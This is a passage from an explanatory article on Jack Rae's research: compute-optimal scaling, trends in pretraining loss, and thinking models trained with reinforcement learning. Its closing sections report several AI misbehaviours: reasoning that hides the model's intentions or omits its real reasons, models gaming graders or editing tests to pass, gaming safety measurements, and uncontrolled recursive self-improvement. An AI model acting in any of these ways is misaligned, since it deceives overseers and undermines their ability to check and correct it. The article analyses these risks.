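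This comparison helps separate compression from model size in Rae's argument. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size but had lower loss and higher scores. It was also trained on almost five times as much text, which could explain both improvements. The comparison includes only two runs at this scale, and the team had also made small changes to the optimiser and the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

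### Correcting the constants

The published constants were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered data on 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the points in one of the original paper's charts. The published formula fitted these data poorly. It also implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20 and the other two methods supported that figure.

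One cause was rounding $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The other was a mistake in the fitting program, which averaged errors instead of adding them up and so stopped too early. One of the original lead authors confirmed this. The corrected values are $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $B = 2085$, $\alpha = 0.348$ and $\beta = 0.366$.

With these constants, the predicted losses are about 2.00 nats for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so the gap is only half as large. But the constants support the main advice more strongly, because 1% more data and 1% more parameters now help Chinchilla almost equally, as you'd expect at the best split. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found the advice to be robust.

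The estimate of the loss floor, $E$, is less certain. Correcting the fit raised it by 0.13 nats, more than twice the gap in loss that the original constants predicted between Gopher and Chinchilla. $E$ is extrapolated from imperfect models, so it is not a measurement of how unpredictable English is.

Twenty tokens per parameter is also the best ratio only if the cost of running the model is ignored. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that smaller models are cheaper to run, so developers who expect many users often train them on far more text per parameter.

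### Retrieval and routing

DeepMind also looked for ways to lower the loss without making the whole network bigger. RETRO, a model by Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues that Rae co-authored, retrieves text from a huge database instead of storing everything in its parameters. It divides its input into short chunks, searches the database for passages similar to each chunk, and uses attention to draw on those passages and the text that followed them when predicting the next tokens. According to the Gopher paper, a version with 7 billion parameters matched GPT-3's language modelling with less than a tenth of the training compute. It's hard to say how to assess such a model as a compressor, because anyone decoding a compressed file needs the database too.

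*Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022), by Aidan Clark and colleagues, studies networks that send each token through only some of their parameters. It found that adding more specialised parts to these networks helps less as the model grows. Hoffmann and colleagues note that Clark's group trained every model on the same number of tokens, which may have made the benefit look smaller than it is.

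### Whether pretraining still improves

Progress can look much steadier from inside a lab than it does to the public. Rae told The Cognitive Revolution in 2025 that the capabilities his colleagues track often show "almost like scarily predictable improvement". He had seen this in both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Nobody knows in advance which change to the method will help, but together the changes produce a smooth trend. The public notices progress only when a release crosses some threshold of usefulness.

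Simple arithmetic can produce such a jump. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and any mistake ruins it. If a model's accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of finishing the task goes from about 1% to 36%.

Scaling laws predict smooth but diminishing gains from added compute. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining avoidable loss. The first tenfold increase beyond Chinchilla would lower the loss by 0.05 nats, and the second by less than 0.04. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the age of scaling, which he dated from 2020 to 2025, was over and that the field was returning to an age of research. One reason he gave was that pretraining data is finite.

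Better methods can make up for some of this. When Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, it said its rebuilt pretraining could match Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with less than a tenth of the compute. Rae worked at Meta by then, but the claim is the company's. The comparison is also only with Meta's own model, so we can't infer much from it about the best models elsewhere.

Better evidence came from OpenAI in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, took a position very close to Rae's, writing that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from "training a compressor" on a very large body of data (Pachocki, 2026). He proposed that labs publish their loss and use it in shared safety standards. He also released OpenAI's own figures for how well its base models predict a held-out sample of the company's code.

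GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Later models got below 0.8, and OpenAI says that one at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, the subject where Gopher had gained so little from scale. (These figures aren't comparable with Chinchilla's 1.94, because the text and the tokens are different.)

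*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to this record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

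Sutskever had a point about the period before he spoke. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) observes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining. Starting with GPT-5.3, the loss dropped quickly. Raschka (2026) takes the data as support for the title of his article, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, and for 2026 that seems right. The figures don't show how much of the drop came from scale alone and how much from the kind of research Sutskever was calling for.

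The curve itself calls for some caution. The held-out sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement, though Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this. OpenAI also switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. If each new token held 5% more text, a model as good as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91, so the flat years might hide some progress. The switch wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026, which came much later.

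Even a perfect measurement of loss would miss much of the progress in capabilities. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same base-model perplexity, scores on a general index of capabilities still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure that this holds for the leading closed models. If it does, a limit on pretraining loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

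Rae's smooth curves make the next loss fairly easy to guess, at least while the trend lasts, but they don't show what a model with that loss will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

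## Thinking models and Rae's views on AGI and safety

A model's abilities also depend on test-time compute, the amount of computing it does after someone asks it a question. Until late 2024, most chatbots began answering immediately, so they had little chance to work on a hard problem first.

In *Thinking Deeper in Gemini* (2025), a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, Rae described this limit as the latest in a series of bottlenecks. Early language models counted how often each sequence of words occurred, but the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five. Recurrent networks removed that limit, and attention then removed the limits of their fixed-size state. The remaining bottleneck was the amount of computation between the question and the answer. A transformer passes every token through the same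 stack of layers, so it does the same amount of computation before it starts answering a riddle as it does for a research problem of the same length. A bigger model does more computation per token, but it does so on easy questions as well as hard ones.

### A loop of intermediate tokens

Google's name for the remedy is "thinking". The model writes intermediate text, the chain of thought, before its final answer:

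1. It reads the question and predicts a first thinking token.
2. It adds that token to its context and runs the whole network again to get the next one.
3. It repeats this, and later tokens can build on earlier ones, such as a subtotal or an idea that failed.
4. When it predicts that the thinking should end, it writes the answer with the whole chain in its context.

Rae said this loop can run for thousands or tens of thousands of steps. The model also predicts when to end the loop, so training can teach it to stop early on easy questions.

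Take a model of Chinchilla's size, 70 billion parameters. Each token needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter, or 140 billion. Suppose the question and the answer are 100 tokens each. A direct answer takes 200 × 140 billion = 28 trillion operations. Thinking for 10,000 tokens adds 1,400 trillion, so the total is 51 times as large. But the number of consecutive passes through the network before the first word of the answer rises from 1 to about 10,000. That second figure is the one that matters for problems where each step depends on the last. (The example leaves out the extra cost of attention over a longer context.)

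### Learning from right and wrong answers

Extra tokens only help if the model does something useful with them. After pretraining, the Gemini team gives the model many tasks and rewards it according to whether it solves them. Google keeps its exact recipe private, but in a simple version of this kind of reinforcement learning the model tries each problem several times. Suppose two of eight attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25, so the right attempts are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The program then changes the parameters $\theta$ in proportion to

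$$\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z_i, y_i \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the question, $z_i$ and $y_i$ are the chain of thought and answer in attempt $i$, $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar r$ is the average. This makes every token in a right attempt more likely and every token in a wrong one less likely. Some right attempts contain bad steps, which also get a boost, but over many problems the habits that tend to produce right answers win out.

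This addresses one weakness of compression as a training goal. The final answer accounted for only 10 of the 2,500 bits in the earlier worked solution, but here it determines the entire reward.

Rae's team didn't know at first whether such a vague signal would be enough, or how much structure to build into the thinking stage. Then, in one training run, a model working on a number-prediction puzzle proposed a formula, tested it, wrote that it didn't hold and tried another approach. "We were truly blown away," Rae said. Models later learned to break problems into parts, draft fragments of code and use tools.

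Reinforcement learning may have strengthened a habit of self-correction that the model already had, rather than created it. Rae told The Cognitive Revolution that people often explain their reasoning in essays and online discussions, so pretraining data already contains plenty of examples. He thought this was partly why older models reasoned better when users asked them to think step by step. His team also experimented with human data and with text from other models, and kept whatever worked best. Asking people to write down all their reasoning had produced data of little value.

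Rae considers that insufficient for AGI. He called it "absolutely crucial" that models learn new skills during reinforcement learning and don't just reshape what they learned in pretraining, especially if they are to surpass people eventually. Wei argues similarly in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* that imitation is a good and necessary start, but beating the teacher requires learning from one's own attempts.

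Training can only reward what a model already does at least occasionally. Suppose a problem requires six skills in a row and the model has a 10% chance of getting each one right. It will succeed about once in a million attempts, so it will almost never earn a reward. But if it first practises each skill on easier problems and reaches 90%, its chance on the hard problem rises to 53%. Rae hopes for something like this, with models combining primitive skills into larger ones. Training works best where a program can check the answers. Wei gives the example of sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check. The quality of an essay is much harder to check.

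### From Flash Thinking to Deep Think

Google assembled its thinking team in September or October 2024, and by Rae's account the team had exciting results within about a month. Google released an experimental thinking version of its Flash model that December. Rae didn't see this as a sudden breakthrough, because Google had already been using reinforcement learning to improve Gemini's reasoning before the work on thinking began. Many details had to be right at once, so a team could fix one of five faults, see no improvement and conclude that the whole idea was wrong.

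The first model's thoughts often followed a rigid template. Rae's team wanted to remove it in case it wasted computation. The thoughts were usually in English, even when the question was in another language. The team debated whether this made for a bad product, but the model reasoned well in English.

Gemini 2.5 Pro followed in March 2025. It combined thinking with a million-token context, and Rae said the combination could solve problems that needed both. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, gave it a research codebase of 400,000 tokens and called its command of the material "incredible". In his talk, Rae showed that scores in mathematics, coding and science had risen across successive Gemini releases, along with test-time compute. The later models were better in other ways too, so this doesn't isolate the effect of thinking.

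Google also added thinking budgets to the 2.5 models, which let developers control how much a model reasons. Before that, developers mostly traded quality against cost by choosing between a few model sizes. Rae acknowledged that models sometimes overthink, and he wanted them to judge for themselves how much to think.

Deep Think, a mode built on 2.5 Pro, instead used much more computation on each problem, running several long chains of thought in parallel and combining their ideas. Rae said that in January 2025 the best models had scored almost nothing on the USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached about the 50th percentile of human participants, and Deep Think about the 65th. He didn't say how the answers were graded or how much computation the models used. Later that year Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a project that Yi Tay discusses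 in Web Directions' *Captaining IMO Gold, Deep Think, On-Policy RL, Feeling the AGI in Singapore*.

By late 2026 AI had moved from competition problems to the most famous open problems. Lichtenberg reported in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, which he had worked out with the company's model Claude. This is the kind of work Rae hoped for when he talked about models pushing the frontier of human understanding, although one can't tell from a proof how much reinforcement learning contributed to it.

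Adjustable thinking also makes models harder to evaluate. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the ICML machine learning conference, Brown argues that a single benchmark score hides capabilities and trends that matter for safety. He proposes plotting performance against compute instead. Otherwise a lab could test a model with little compute, find it safe, and miss what it can do for a user who runs it with a thousand times more.

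### What thinking adds and what AGI still needs

Rae treats thinking as a complement to pretraining. He said that investing in pretraining, human feedback and thinking together gives Google "a multiplicative effect". A simple calculation shows why gains might compound. Suppose a model tries a problem 20 times and can recognise a right answer when it finds one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the model solves the problem 18% of the time. If better pretraining raises that chance to 10%, it succeeds 88% of the time. The extra attempts add 17 percentage points to the weaker model's success rate and 78 to the stronger model's. Rae offered no experiment that measures the effect in Gemini, and it can't stay literally multiplicative for long on tests with a maximum score.

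The limits of test-time compute came up in Rae's joint interview with Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, in Unsupervised Learning's *Google Researchers Noam Shazeer and Jack Rae on Scaling Test-time Compute* (2025). According to a machine-written summary on TubeGraph, test-time compute alone isn't expected to lead to AGI, because a system must also be able to act in complex environments. The summary doesn't attribute this to either guest, so it may be Shazeer's view. But it fits what Rae said on his own less than three weeks later, when he named agents as a very high priority on the way to AGI. He also said that even an optimal text compressor wouldn't be what people want from AGI.

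Thinking is cheap enough to leave a lot of room for growth. According to the same summary, a dollar buys more than a million tokens, so the 10,000 thinking tokens in the earlier example would cost about a cent.

Rae's long-term goal is for models to think for millions of tokens about a small amount of material. His example is Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician who, as Rae tells it, had one textbook and little contact with other mathematicians, and produced volumes of new mathematics by thinking deeply about that book. Current methods are far from that efficient. Sutskever said in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

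Ramanujan's work is an awkward case for the compression argument. A program could list every theorem that follows from a textbook's axioms, so describing his later results would take only the axioms, that program and enough bits to identify his theorems. By this measure his volumes added fairly little to the textbook, yet finding the theorems took years of work. Description length doesn't measure that work, which a model can do by thinking. This may be the clearest reason why better compression isn't the same as better thinking.

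Rae is relaxed about the definition of AGI. "The current systems to me feel like AGI," he said in April 2025, because Gemini 2.5 Pro could write a complex codebase in one attempt, which had seemed futuristic three years earlier. He expected many more people to agree once models had much better memory, deeper reasoning and the ability to use many tools in open-ended settings. He said it was hard to say when this would happen, but it seemed to be "coming quite fast". These are impressions, and he proposed no way to test them.

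### Whether people can follow the reasoning

Rae called the chain of thought a scratch space where the model works out how to respond accurately and safely. He said one philosophy is to let the model carry on even if the text repeats itself, as long as the answer improves. Google showed users the raw chain of thought at the time, but was considering summaries.

Researchers at OpenAI had recently warned that training a model to produce acceptable-looking thoughts can teach it to hide bad intentions rather than give them up. Labenz asked Rae twice whether labs should therefore avoid such training altogether. Rae said any thoughts shown to users should be faithful to the model's computation, and that labs probably shouldn't add training objectives that encourage deceit. He accepted the concern but didn't endorse a complete ban.

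In practice, Rae's hands-off approach is mostly consistent with the warning. Rewarding only the answer puts no direct pressure on the model to make its thoughts look innocent. But it doesn't make them honest either, because a model can earn the full reward with a chain of thought that leaves out the real reason for its answer.

Another approach would do without readable thoughts. In the ordinary loop, only the chosen token passes from the top of the network back to the bottom, and with a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, it carries at most 17 bits. Researchers at Meta had instead fed the network's final vector, a long list of numbers, straight back in as the next input. TWIML AI's *Scaling Up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning with Jonas Geiping* (2025) covers a related design that repeats some of its computation internally, doing more for difficult tokens. Both designs can carry far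 more information from step to step, but people can't read the vectors.

Rae opposed putting a taboo on reasoning in vectors before anyone had studied it properly. If researchers could make the vectors interpretable and safe, he saw no reason not to pursue them. He compared them to MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing system that searched over vectors instead of board positions, and said people could still decode those vectors into positions. Labenz replied that a game always has a definite position to decode to, while a general-purpose model has no such reference, which is the weakest point of the comparison. Rae answered that researchers need tools to check thoughts against the underlying computation whether the thoughts are words or vectors.

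He was optimistic about getting such tools. He expected interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, to keep pace with capability, because stronger models also speed up interpretability research. Labenz thought most of the field disagreed, and pointed out that Anthropic's latest tracing method explained only about half of a model's behaviour. It is reasonable to expect stronger models to do more of the research work, as Rae argues. But reinforcement learning improves models fastest where answers are easy to check, and it's hard to check whether an explanation of a model's internals is right. Labenz had seen automatic labels for a model's internal features that he would never have chosen. Researchers would also have to trust the models that help them.

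### Safety reports and reward-driven training

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests and limitations. Rae said the release was experimental, meant partly to gather feedback from users, and that the card would come when the model became generally available. He first described Google's safety testing as probably unprecedented in the industry, then added that experimental models might get a different tier of testing. His defence was weak, because people were already using the model for real work. Google published a short model card in April 2025, a few weeks after the release.

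Meta, Rae's next employer, later published much more about one of its models. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* is over 100 pages long and examines, among other things, whether the model can tell testing from real use and whether it admits earlier misbehaviour. Outsiders can at least examine the methods, though the report's length doesn't guarantee that the testing was good.

Rae described his group as "a pretty outcome driven team" that would use whatever training recipe gave the best results and generalisation. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has warned that this kind of training can reward models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models may learn to exploit the grading.

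For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the score and the goal are nearly the same, but they differ more on longer and more open-ended tasks. A coding model rewarded when all tests pass can get the reward by fixing the program or by changing the tests. Rae said that results should include safety and factuality, and that training models well with reinforcement learning carries "a lot of responsibility". But if a model can also game the safety measurements, choosing the recipe with the best results won't reveal the problem.

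Rae has said little in public about these questions since he joined Meta, so his known views date from before the advances of 2026. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has been more outspoken. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, reports that after Alpöge published his proof, Wang wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and urged the industry to stop treating that path as inevitable. In the 2025 interview with Rae and Shazeer, TubeGraph lists Gemini 3.0 writing Gemini 4.0, a version of the same process, as a significant milestone for AI.
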